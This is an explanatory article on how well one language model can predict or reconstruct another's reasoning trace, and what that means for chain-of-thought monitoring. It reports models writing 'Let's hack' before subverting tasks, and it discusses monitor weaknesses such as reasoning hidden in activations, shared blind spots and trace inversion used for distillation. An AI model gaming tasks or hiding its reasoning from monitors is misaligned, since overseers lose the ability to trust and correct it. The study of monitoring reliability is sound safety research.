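# Whether a separate model can predict another model's chain of thought, and what that means for monitoring

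## Reasoning traces, separate networks and measures of prediction

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a chain of thought, or trace, in ordinary language before it gives its final answer. AI developers now have other models read these traces for signs of misbehaviour. How well a monitoring model could have predicted the trace it reads is an open question, and so is whether accurate prediction would show any understanding of the process that produced the trace. Both answers depend on what "predicting" means, how separate the two networks are, and how prediction is scored.

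### How a model writes a trace

A network's weights are the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes each time it processes text. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. It then outputs a next-token distribution, which *Fast Inference via Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (Mohri, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) defines as a list of the probabilities that each entry in the model's vocabulary comes next, given the context so far. The vocabularies in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) have up to about 152,000 entries.

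To produce text, software draws one token at random from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. Greedy decoding, the low-temperature extreme, always takes the most likely token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) treats greedy decoding as sampling from a distribution in which all tokens except the most likely one have probability zero.

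A reasoning model writes its trace by this loop and then continues into the answer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced a widely used open reasoning model, gives a template with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. The same weights produce both parts, and the only difference is that the answer is generated with the whole trace in context. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) writes the probability of an answer token as p(a_t | q, r, a_<t), where q is the question, r is the trace and a_<t is the answer tokens before a_t.

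DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the training software sampled 16 outputs at temperature 1 and rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting, but not the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the outputs grew longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. For the released R1 model, DeepSeek first supplied examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and later added a reward for keeping to one language. A trace's style therefore depends partly on deliberate shaping and partly on what happened to earn reward. Because the procedure samples many outputs per question, there is no single trace that the model "would" write for a given prompt.

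### Why developers have other models read traces

The main argument for reading traces comes from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. Within one pass, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can return from a late layer to an early one only through a written token, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. They infer that a transformer must use its trace as working memory on hard enough tasks, and add that humans can by default understand what it contains. Training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words in their usual senses, but nothing in the architecture enforces this default, and the incriminating part of the reasoning could still take place in the activations.

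Korbak and colleagues also give a weaker reason, which is that models often write out their reasoning even on tasks that don't require it. A monitor can use that tendency, but further training could remove it.

Reasoning traces are usually read by a model because there is too much text for people to review. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. A second language model can read the trace instead. The traces OpenAI examined were often blunt, with phrases such as "Let's hack" before an attempt to subvert a task. The monitor reads the trace along with other relevant information, such as the model's actions, and flags what looks suspicious. Its operators can then block the action, replace it or look more closely.

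By late 2026 this was routine inside the large laboratories. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes a four-layer system at OpenAI: small classifiers called probes read the activations, a model reads the conversation and the trace, an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases, and a further check compares sensitive workloads with network records. According to the same comparison, Anthropic's monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch. Both companies therefore rely on one network reading another's text for much of their oversight. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, endorses the practice as one layer of defence but cautions that traces may not perfectly reflect the internal computation. Their faithfulness, meaning how closely they reflect that computation, needs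 separate evidence.

### Four meanings of "predicting the chain of thought"

The target is the model that writes the trace, and a predictor is a model that tries to predict that trace. "Predicting the chain of thought" can refer to at least four different tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another.

Continuation is the easiest kind of prediction to measure. The predictor receives the prompt and the start of the target's true trace, and gives a probability distribution for the next token. It then receives the true token before predicting the next one, so its errors don't carry forward. Speculative decoding, a method of speeding up a large model, is similar. A small draft model proposes a few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. When the large model rejects a token, it supplies a replacement, and the draft model continues from the corrected text. Most measurements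 of how well one network predicts another's trace come from work on speculative decoding.

Writing the trace from the prompt alone is harder. Nobody corrects the predictor along the way, so once it writes "wait" where the target wrote "so", it is continuing a different text. A word-for-word match is a poor test because the target itself would fail it if run a second time. Better tests check whether the two traces use the same method, reach the same intermediate results or make the same mistake.

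Writing a whole trace from the prompt is harder than continuing a partial one because the predictor has to commit to a text. The difference disappears if the predictor only has to assign probabilities. By the chain rule of probability, the probability it gives the whole trace is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the prompt and the true tokens before it.

In reconstruction the predictor sees the prompt and the finished answer, and works backwards to the trace. The task arises when a developer shows users the answer and hides the reasoning. Bayes' rule sets out what a good reconstruction requires:

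P(r | q, a) ∝ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The predictor has to account for both how likely the target was to write the trace r and how likely that trace was to end in the answer a. Most answers can be reached in many ways, so a reconstructed trace can be fluent, valid and consistent with the answer but still describe reasoning that the target never used.

A monitor's task is to predict behaviour: given the trace, it judges, for example, whether the model will tamper with the tests or has already done so. It is scored on its rates of misses and false alarms, and the exact wording of the trace matters only as evidence. A small model from the target's own family might give high probability to every token of a dangerous plan without being able to tell that the plan is dangerous, while a capable model from another company might give the phrasing low probability and still flag the plan correctly.

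Success at any of these tasks still falls short of knowing the computation inside the target that produced both the trace and the behaviour.

### How separate two networks are

"A different model" covers a wide range of relationships to the target. At one end, the predictor is a second running copy of the target, with the same weights. It computes the same next-token distributions from the same context, but its random draws will differ.

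Two models can also have different weights but share a base model, the network produced by the first, general stage of training. Their weights can remain detectably related even after long further training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed statistical tests that compare the weights of two models. They applied the tests to 21 open models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

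"Same family" is a looser term, usually meaning that models share a developer, a product name and similar training recipes. One model in a family can also inherit weights directly from another, which may not be clear from the family name. For example, Zhu and colleagues describe how the starting weights of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B came from a pruned version of Llama 3.1-8B.

Two models may also share a teacher. In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek, for example, released several small models distilled from R1. Such models can learn the teacher's patterns of reasoning even when their weights started from unrelated random numbers. The least closely related models share no ancestor or teacher, only overlapping training data, which is common when the data come from the public web.

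Researchers define "independent" differently. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their initial random weights were independent, even if one is a distillation of the other or both were trained on identical data. Meng calls a draft model independent if it was not trained on the target's outputs. The "cross-family" pair in Meng's study is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and both names contain "Qwen", the name of Alibaba's model family. A result from that pair is evidence about models whose recent training differs, but much weaker evidence about unrelated models.

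Few public models are likely to be strictly independent, meaning that they share no ancestor, teacher or training text. Outsiders can rarely check whether two models are independent. Some tests compare the models' weights, which developers of closed models keep private. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests that examine only a suspect model's behaviour or text, but running them requires the training data of the model it is being compared with, which developers may be reluctant to disclose.

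The behaviour of public models is consistent with the suspicion that they have much in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Pairs of models on the Helm leaderboard agreed about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On a larger Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for those links. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, although the researchers could find no public evidence of a relationship between the two.

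These figures overstate the case somewhat, because unrelated models, and people, tend to make the same mistake when a question has one tempting wrong option. They also cover only final choices, not traces. But the link with accuracy appears to hold beyond one dataset. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

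A monitor closely related to its target model should predict the target's phrasing more easily, but it may also miss what the target misses. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The institute had a practical reason for concern because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full traces of OpenAI's systems.

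### Scoring a prediction

Let p be the target's next-token distribution at some point in a trace, and q the predictor's. When the target draws a token x, the predictor's surprise is −ln q(x). That is zero if the predictor was certain of the token and large if it thought the token unlikely. With natural logarithms the unit of surprise is the nat. The average surprise, over the tokens the target might draw, is the cross-entropy:

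H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. It expresses the average surprise as a number of equally likely options, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a fair coin toss at each token.

Some of this surprise is unavoidable. The target's own entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the average surprise left for a predictor whose probabilities are exactly right. The rest is the penalty for having the wrong probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]. For any token, −ln q(x) equals −ln p(x) plus ln[p(x)/q(x)]. Averaging both sides over p gives

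H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. An exact copy of the target therefore achieves the lowest possible cross-entropy, H(p). To predict a sampled trace exactly, the copy would also need the target's random numbers, because the probabilities alone don't determine which tokens are drawn. Under greedy decoding there is no random draw, so the entropy is zero and a perfect copy could in principle reproduce the whole trace. A prediction score therefore means little without the sampling settings used to generate the trace.

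Other measures compare the two distributions directly, regardless of which token is sampled. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|. Overlap is the probability mass the distributions share, Σ min(p(x), q(x)). It equals one minus the total variation distance, because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference. Leviathan and colleagues showed that overlap is also the acceptance rate in speculative decoding when text is sampled. The draft model samples a token from q, and the target model keeps it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). Averaged over the draft model's choices, this probability is Σ min(p(x), q(x)).

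Suppose that a target has just reached a provisional result, and that only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Target p | Predictor q | min(p, q) | −p ln p | −p ln q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.485 |
| "Wait" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.322 | 0.241 |
| "Let" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.161 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.802 | 0.887 |

The overlap is 0.8 and the total variation distance is 0.2. The target's entropy is about 0.80 nats and the cross-entropy is about 0.89, and the difference between them, the KL divergence, is about 0.085. The predictor's perplexity is about 2.43, while an exact copy of the target would have the lowest possible, 2.23. About 90% of the cross-entropy comes from the target's own randomness, so a better predictor could remove only the remaining 10%. An exact copy would have an overlap of 1, but its best single guess, "So", would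 still be wrong 30% of the time.

Real models have plenty of this randomness. For a target with 7 billion weights, *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average entropy of 1.25 nats per token in chat and 0.89 in code, which correspond to perplexity floors of roughly 3.5 and 2.4. Yet the target accepted slightly more of the draft model's tokens in chat than in code. Text can be hard to predict even when the two models have similar uncertainty about it.

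Checking whether two models have the same top choice can be badly misleading when two tokens are nearly tied. In Meng's example, the target gives one token a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, and the predictor reverses them. Their top choices disagree every time, although the overlap is 0.98. But overlap barely registers rare tokens. If the target uses a token 1% of the time and the predictor gives it zero probability, the overlap falls by only 0.01, while the KL divergence becomes infinite. A high average overlap therefore should not give much reassurance to someone monitoring for rare events.

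Small differences also add up over a long text. If every position in a 1,000-token trace resembled the worked example, the trace's total entropy would be about 800 nats, and the target itself would have around a 1 in 10^348 chance of writing any given typical trace again. The KL divergence would total about 85 nats, so even a predictor with an overlap of 0.8 at each token would typically give the whole trace a probability about 10^37 times lower than the target does.

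By the same arithmetic, learning the finished answer cannot, on average, reduce uncertainty about the trace by more than the answer's own entropy. A choice among four options has an entropy of at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so learning it removes almost none of the 800 nats. A long proof or a computer program can remove far more, because it may restate much of the reasoning that led to it.

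## Predicting a trace token by token

Most measurements of how well one model can continue another's text come from speculative decoding, a method for making large models generate text faster. One model guesses the next tokens and the large model checks them, which also produces a record of how often the guesses are accepted.

### How speculative decoding works

A large model writes slowly because each token needs its own run of the network. Leviathan and colleagues noticed that memory traffic, more than arithmetic, often limits the speed of these runs, so the same hardware can check several proposed tokens at once with little delay. Speculative decoding uses that spare capacity in repeated rounds:

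1. The draft model writes a few tokens, each based on the text so far and on its own earlier guesses in the round.
2. The target runs once over the whole draft and computes its own distribution at every position.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right and keeps each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the target's probability for that token and q is the draft model's.
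4. At the first rejection, the software draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q) and discards the rest of the draft. If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from the target.

In the earlier three-token example, the target's probabilities for "So", "Wait" and "Let" were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the predictor's were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Used as a draft model, the predictor proposes "So" with probability 0.5, and the software always keeps it. It proposes "Wait" with probability 0.3, and the software keeps two-thirds of those proposals, which contributes 0.2. "Let" contributes another 0.1. The total acceptance rate is 0.8, the same as the overlap. In the other 20% of cases, the software always substitutes "So", the only token whose probability the predictor underestimated. "So" therefore appears with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, the same as if the target had run alone.

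The same calculation works for any two models. Accepted tokens contribute min(p, q) and replacements contribute the remainder, p − min(p, q). A poor draft model therefore slows generation but doesn't change the distribution of the text, and the average acceptance rate measures the overlap between the two models' predictions along traces that the target could have written by itself.

*Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual acceptance rule with a stricter one that counts a guess only if it matches a token the target draws separately. If the predictor is an exact copy of the target, the usual rule accepts every token, but the stricter rule does not. In the example, two copies of the target would draw the same token with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The predictor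 with an overlap of 0.8 would match the target's draw only 43% of the time.

Even a very simple model can achieve some overlap. Leviathan and colleagues used a bigram model, which is a table of how often one token follows another, as the draft model for a translation model with 11 billion weights, and the overlap was about 0.2. A neural network with 77 million weights reached 0.62 when it and the translation model both sampled at temperature 1. A fair part of any acceptance rate may therefore reflect regularities of language that a model can predict without understanding the problem.

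### Meng's measurements on mathematical traces

Meng made the most detailed measurements on reasoning traces, in an October 2026 preprint. The target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which worked through all 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark with up to 16,384 tokens for each. One draft model was the 1.5-billion-parameter version from the same series. The other, which Meng labelled cross-family, was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general assistant model of the same size. Each draft model proposed five tokens per round. Meng tested both draft models with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 0.6, for about 1.78 million rounds in total.

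Under sampling, the target kept an average of 3.94 of the five tokens from the same-family draft and 2.67 from the cross-family draft. If every position were equally hard, these averages would correspond to overlaps of about 0.92 and 0.80. In a separate run on the first 100 problems, the directly measured same-family overlap was 0.927 at temperature 0.3, 0.922 at 0.6 and 0.915 at 0.9.

Acceptance did not decline as the traces grew longer. Meng compared the two halves of each trace, so that long, hard problems would not distort the comparison. Under sampling, overlap was 0.010 higher in the second half for the same-family draft and 0.030 higher for the cross-family draft. Meng attributes 30–45% of the rise in acceptance to later parts of a trace containing more numbers and operators. Evidence on very long traces is limited, because under sampling only 33 problems reached 8,000 tokens and 11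 reached 12,000.

Before making these comparisons, Meng removed the traces that reached the length limit. Under greedy decoding there were 46, and in most of them the target kept rechecking its own work. All 46 ended in a wrong answer, yet acceptance in their long tails was close to 0.99. The target was easiest to predict where its reasoning had broken down, which is a reason not to treat predictability as a sign of good reasoning.

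### Changes of direction

The average hides large differences between kinds of token. Numbers and operators had acceptance rates of at least 0.93 in every configuration. Rates were lower for words that often signal a second thought, such as "wait", "however" and "check". Under sampling, these words had an acceptance rate of 0.788 with the same-family draft and 0.444 with the cross-family one.

Meng sorted tokens by what the draft model had proposed. The 0.788 is therefore the rate at which the target model accepted a proposed "wait", and it gives little information about how often the draft model failed to propose a "wait" that the target would have written. These words are also rare, with eight such markers together making up 0.85% of positions in Meng's count. If the draft model proposes them about that often, a 21% rejection rate on them accounts for only around 2% of all rejections. The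 failure rate per token is highest at changes of direction, but most failures must occur in ordinary prose.

Meng attributes the failures to the target's high entropy at these points, but entropy can't be the whole explanation, because an exact copy would overlap fully with the target however undecided the target was. Meng's temperature test is also evidence against this explanation. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 made both models more random, and the rate at which the draft's reflection word was also the target's top choice fell from 0.707 to 0.520. But the acceptance rate for those words rose from 0.785 to 0.809. The test covered at most about 2,000 reflection tokens, so the small rise may be noise, but there was no sign of a fall. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* also found only a weak relation between the target's entropy and acceptance,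 with correlations between −0.15 and −0.20. The failures seem to come more from the two models' different tendencies to reconsider at a given point than from randomness.

Where a reasoning model might reconsider is easier to predict than whether it will. In *Speculative Thinking*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that about 80% of the "wait"s in traces from a 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model came right after a paragraph break. They also found that smaller models used reflective phrases more often, especially in wrong answers. A small draft model may therefore propose "wait" where a larger model from the same family would continue without reconsidering.

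These moments have a disproportionate effect on the rest of the trace. Yang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-weight model write a trace but gave some passages to the 32-billion-weight model, mainly where the small model began to reflect, affirm or verify. On MATH-500, the large model wrote 19% of the tokens, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.4%, and average output length fell from 5,439 tokens to 4,583. Some of that gain would probably come from letting a stronger model write any fifth of the trace, but the experiment didn't test this by having the large model take over at random points.

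Meng tried to fix the weakness by training the same-family draft on about 10,000 correct traces. One version gave extra weight to reflection words, and another to high-entropy positions. Neither beat a draft whose training weighted all tokens equally, and no difference exceeded 0.02 tokens per round. Because the training adjusted only a small add-on to the draft's weights, the result doesn't rule out that a larger or more extensively trained predictor could do better.

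### Why published rejection rates differ

Yang and colleagues reported a much less favourable figure in April 2025. With a 7-billion-weight draft model and a 32-billion-weight target, both distilled from R1, the target had to regenerate nearly 50% of the tokens. Draft length explains most of the gap between this result and the overlap of 0.92, because Yang and colleagues drafted 20 tokens per round and Meng drafted five.

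A rejection removes the failed token and everything after it, as *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes in its description of the method. Some of the discarded tokens might have been perfectly acceptable. If the acceptance probability is α at every position, the expected share of an n-token draft that survives is

α(1 − αⁿ) / [n(1 − α)]

With an acceptance probability (α) of 0.92, about 78% of a five-token draft is kept, but only 47% of a 20-token draft. At 0.93, 49% of a 20-token draft would be lost, which is very close to what Yang and colleagues reported. They don't define their rejection rate, so this reading is likely but not certain. If it is correct, the two experiments found nearly the same overlap.

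### How separate the networks were

Meng's target and both draft models, including the cross-family draft, appear to descend from the Qwen2.5 series. Yang and colleagues describe the R1-distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights as distilled versions of Qwen2.5. The target and the cross-family draft both have "Qwen" in their names, and Meng found that their vocabularies have 151,658 tokens in common, with no conflicts.

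The two draft models differ mainly in that the same-family one, like the target, learned from R1's outputs, so the drop in overlap from 0.92 to 0.80 is better evidence about the effect of lacking a shared teacher than about separate ancestry. The sharper drop on reflection words fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues observe that models without reasoning training seldom produce these words, so Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had little chance to learn when they appear in an R1-style trace.

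Models from different families usually divide text into different tokens. One model may have a single token for "Scaling" where another uses "Scal" and "ing", so their probabilities can't be compared directly. Timor and colleagues offer several remedies, one of which restricts the draft model to tokens that both vocabularies contain. *TokenTiming* (Xiao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead converts the draft to plain text, divides it again with the target's vocabulary, and aligns the two token sequences to transfer the draft's probabilities.

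Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on translation, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. The table gives the share of drafted tokens that were accepted for six of their 25 pairs.

| Target | Draft | Relationship | Shared-token method | TokenTiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Different families | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Different bases, same teacher | 0.29 | 0.37 |
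| Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Different families | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Phi-4 | Qwen3-0.6B | Different families | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Same family | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Same family | 0.44 | 0.45 |

These shares count tokens discarded after a rejection as misses, so they understate overlap. If every draft had been five tokens long, shares of 0.19 to 0.45 would correspond to overlaps of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. The same-family pairs had the highest shares, which hardly depended on the method. But the share for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-0.5B doubled when the method changed, so small differences between the unrelated pairs mean little.

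A shared teacher may help prediction across model families. The R1-distilled Qwen draft scored 0.37 with the R1-distilled Llama target but 0.22 with the ordinary Llama-3.1-70B. With the shared-token method, the scores were 0.29 and 0.20. Qwen3-0.6B showed no such consistent advantage.

All these draft models are much smaller than their targets because they have to be fast. A company that wanted to predict a trace for monitoring could use a predictor as large as the target. The results therefore show that small models from other families can predict a substantial part of a target's text, but not how well a large one would do.

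### Drafts that learn from the target

Many of the fastest systems reuse parts of the target instead of drafting with a separate model, and *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* describes several such designs. Medusa adds output layers that guess several future tokens from the target's current activations. EAGLE predicts the target's upcoming activations and converts them into tokens with the target's own last layer. Other systems draft with only the target's early layers, or with a compressed version of the whole model. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, lists other drafting systems that share activations or embeddings (internal representations of tokens) with the target. A high acceptance rate from such a system shows that the target's internal state contains information about its next few words, but it is not evidence that a reader of the text could have predicted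 them.

A model with separate weights isn't necessarily independent of its target either. The draft model in *OmniDraft* (2025) has its own vocabulary, but it adapts to its target through training while in use, so its success partly reflects what it has learned about that target.

Specialised training isn't always necessary, however. *Distributed Speculative Inference (DSI)* (2024) reports a 93% acceptance rate between off-the-shelf StarCoder models with 168 million and 15 billion weights, which had similar training on similar data. Training on the target also doesn't always help with long traces. Meng cites earlier work that found specially trained drafts became useless after about 20,000 tokens and attributed this to training on much shorter texts. The steady acceptance rate of Meng's drafts, which had no special training, is consistent with that explanation, but Meng did not test a specially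 trained draft under the same conditions.

### From one token to a whole trace

Because the target model corrects every mistake, the draft model only has to predict what usually follows a given line of reasoning and rarely has to find that line itself. An overlap of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that the draft model could come close to predicting the whole trace on its own.

If positions were independent, the chance of 100 acceptances in a row would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, at 0.92 per token, and about two in ten billion at 0.80. But real positions are not independent. A passage of routine algebra with an acceptance rate of 0.99 would have about a 37% chance of 100 acceptances in a row, while a passage full of decisions would have a much lower chance than the average rate suggests. A hundred tokens is only about a paragraph. According to Yang and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight target averages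 nearly 4,000 tokens on MATH-500, so an overlap of 0.92 would mean roughly 300 corrections in a typical output.

Some corrections don't matter, since "so" and "therefore" can lead to the same next step. Acceptance rates can't separate harmless differences in wording from a different choice of method, because each token is corrected before it can affect the rest of the trace. Running the models without correction gives a better idea of how much their differences matter. Yang and colleagues ran Meng's target and same-family draft separately on the same benchmark. The 7-billion-weight target solved 92.8% of the problems with an average output of 3,975 tokens. The 1.5-billion-weight draft solved 83.2%, and its outputs were 37% longer. Two models can therefore share more than nine-tenths of their probability at each step and still produce traces that differ in length and in whether they reach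 the right answer when each writes alone.

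## Reconstructing a hidden trace from the answer

In speculative decoding, the draft model predicts from the target's actual text plus its own last few guesses. But users of commercial reasoning models usually get only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, so several research groups have built models that write a trace to fit the answer.

### Why providers hide traces

Providers hide traces for both commercial and safety reasons. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of its o1 reasoning models, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if developers don't train the model to make its trace presentable, and it did not want users to see the unpolished trace. In 2025 OpenAI suggested that a separate model could summarise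 or clean up traces for users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers open models whose traces developers can read. It still advises against showing those traces to end users, because they may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for reasoning in its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes a summary of the trace, which newer Claude models omit unless the user requests it. Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent misuse. One likely concern is distillation by competitors, since a small model learns more from a real trace than from an answer. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, note that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several rival laboratories of large-scale distillation. They tested whether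 hiding the trace prevents distillation.

### Training a model to write the missing trace

Zhang and colleagues' method, trace inversion, needs a surrogate model whose traces are open. The researchers collect the surrogate's answers and traces for a set of prompts, then train another model, the inverter, with a cross-entropy loss to predict each trace from its prompt and answer. A second version of the inverter also receives a summary of the trace. The researchers then give the inverter prompts and answers from the target, the model whose traces are hidden, and it writes a trace for each pair. In effect, the inverter learns the surrogate's P(r | q, a), so the method relies on the target's distribution being similar.

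The researchers tested the method on DeepSeek-R1 because its true traces are available for comparison. The surrogate was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scores 33% on JEEBench, a set of science and mathematics exam questions. R1 scores 87%. They trained the inverter from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also trained an inverter on R1's traces for other problems, and prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write traces without any inverter training. R1's true traces averaged 6,131 tokens.

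| Reconstruction method | Summary given? | Average tokens | Token F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | Yes | 979 | 35.4 | 26.8 | 17.6 |
| Inverter trained on weak surrogate | Yes | 4,972 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 24.8 |
| Inverter trained on R1 | Yes | 5,767 | 64.4 | 66.8 | 29.2 |
| Prompting alone | No | 1,040 | 37.6 | 28.3 | 18.0 |
| Inverter trained on weak surrogate | No | 5,434 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 21.7 |
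| Inverter trained on R1 | No | 6,021 | 57.1 | 65.4 | 28.0 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which gives a token F1 of 64.4 for the inverter trained on R1 with summaries. The paper's text gives 58.0 for the same inverter.

The weak surrogate is more similar to the target than its exam score suggests, because DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs. The inverter therefore learned R1's style indirectly. The experiment shows that a surrogate can work even when it is much less capable than the target, but an inverter trained on an unrelated model's traces might do worse.

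The inverter also received more than a final result. In the paper's example, a vector problem, the "answer" is a worked solution with every line of algebra. The summaries contain still more information. R1 doesn't provide summaries, so the researchers had a Qwen model compress R1's true traces to a median of 537 tokens. An inverter given a summary was therefore partly expanding a description of the trace it was supposed to predict.

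### What the overlap scores measure

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), shown here as a percentage. Precision (P) is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that also occur in the true trace, and recall (R) is the share of the true trace's tokens that also occur in the reconstruction. ROUGE-1 similarly measures shared single words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

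Suppose the true trace contains "so x is 3 not 5" and the reconstruction contains "so x is 5 not 3". The two statements contradict each other, but token F1 and ROUGE-1 are both 100 because they ignore word order. ROUGE-L does consider order, but it is still 67 because the longest sequence the statements share has four of the six words. Scores can also be too low, since two traces that use the same method in different words will score poorly. Traces that use different methods on the same problem will still share its numbers, its symbols and many common words, which raises their scores.

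Length also affects the score. Assuming the usual F1 form of ROUGE-1, a 979-token text can score at most about 28 against a 6,131-token one, even if every word matches. Prompting alone scored 26.8. The maximum is approximate because lengths vary between problems, but the prompted traces seem to have lost most of their points by being short. Much of the benefit of training may therefore have come from learning to write traces as long as R1's.

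### The score of a second R1 trace

Two R1 traces for the same problem would also differ from each other, so the token F1 between them is the natural standard for judging a reconstruction. The inverter's score of 52.8 would be nearly as good as possible if two R1 traces typically scored 55, but poor if they scored 80. Zhang and colleagues' results table doesn't include this comparison.

The nearest substitute is the inverter trained on R1's own traces. If it had learned R1's behaviour perfectly, its output would be statistically the same as a fresh R1 trace that ended in the same response. It scored 57 to 64 on token F1 and 28 to 29 on ROUGE-L. Real second traces might score higher, because the inverter imitates R1 imperfectly. But by this rough standard, the weak-surrogate inverter's ROUGE-L of 22 to 25 is not especially low. The comparison also suggests that ROUGE-L can barely distinguish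 an accurate reconstruction from any competent solution in R1's style.

A lower reference point would also help. The researchers could have had the weak surrogate solve each problem without seeing R1's answer, then compared its trace with R1's. If the token F1 were also near 50, most of the inverter's score would come from the topic and a shared style, and very little from what it inferred about the particular trace.

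*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did use pairs of independently generated traces as a reference, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems. Traces elicited in a different way often had about as much ROUGE overlap with a normal trace as two normal traces had with each other. Overlap depends on the length and subject of the texts, so these scores can't serve as the missing reference for R1, but the same comparison could be run on R1 with little effort.

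### How much the response reveals about its own trace

In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a way to cancel out much of the effect of topic and general style. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model to reconstruct traces for many target models, without giving it the target's identity. Each training example paired a real trace with a made-up one for the same question and response, and training raised the probability of the real trace relative to the made-up one. The real traces came from the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen model families.

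For each MATH-500 problem, the researchers made one reconstruction from the target's own response and another from the response of a model from a different family. They kept only cases where both responses reached the same final answer. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then compared both reconstructions with the target's true trace and chose the more similar one, and a tie counted as half a win. If responses contained no information about their traces beyond the final answer, the reconstruction from the target's own response would win 50% of the time.

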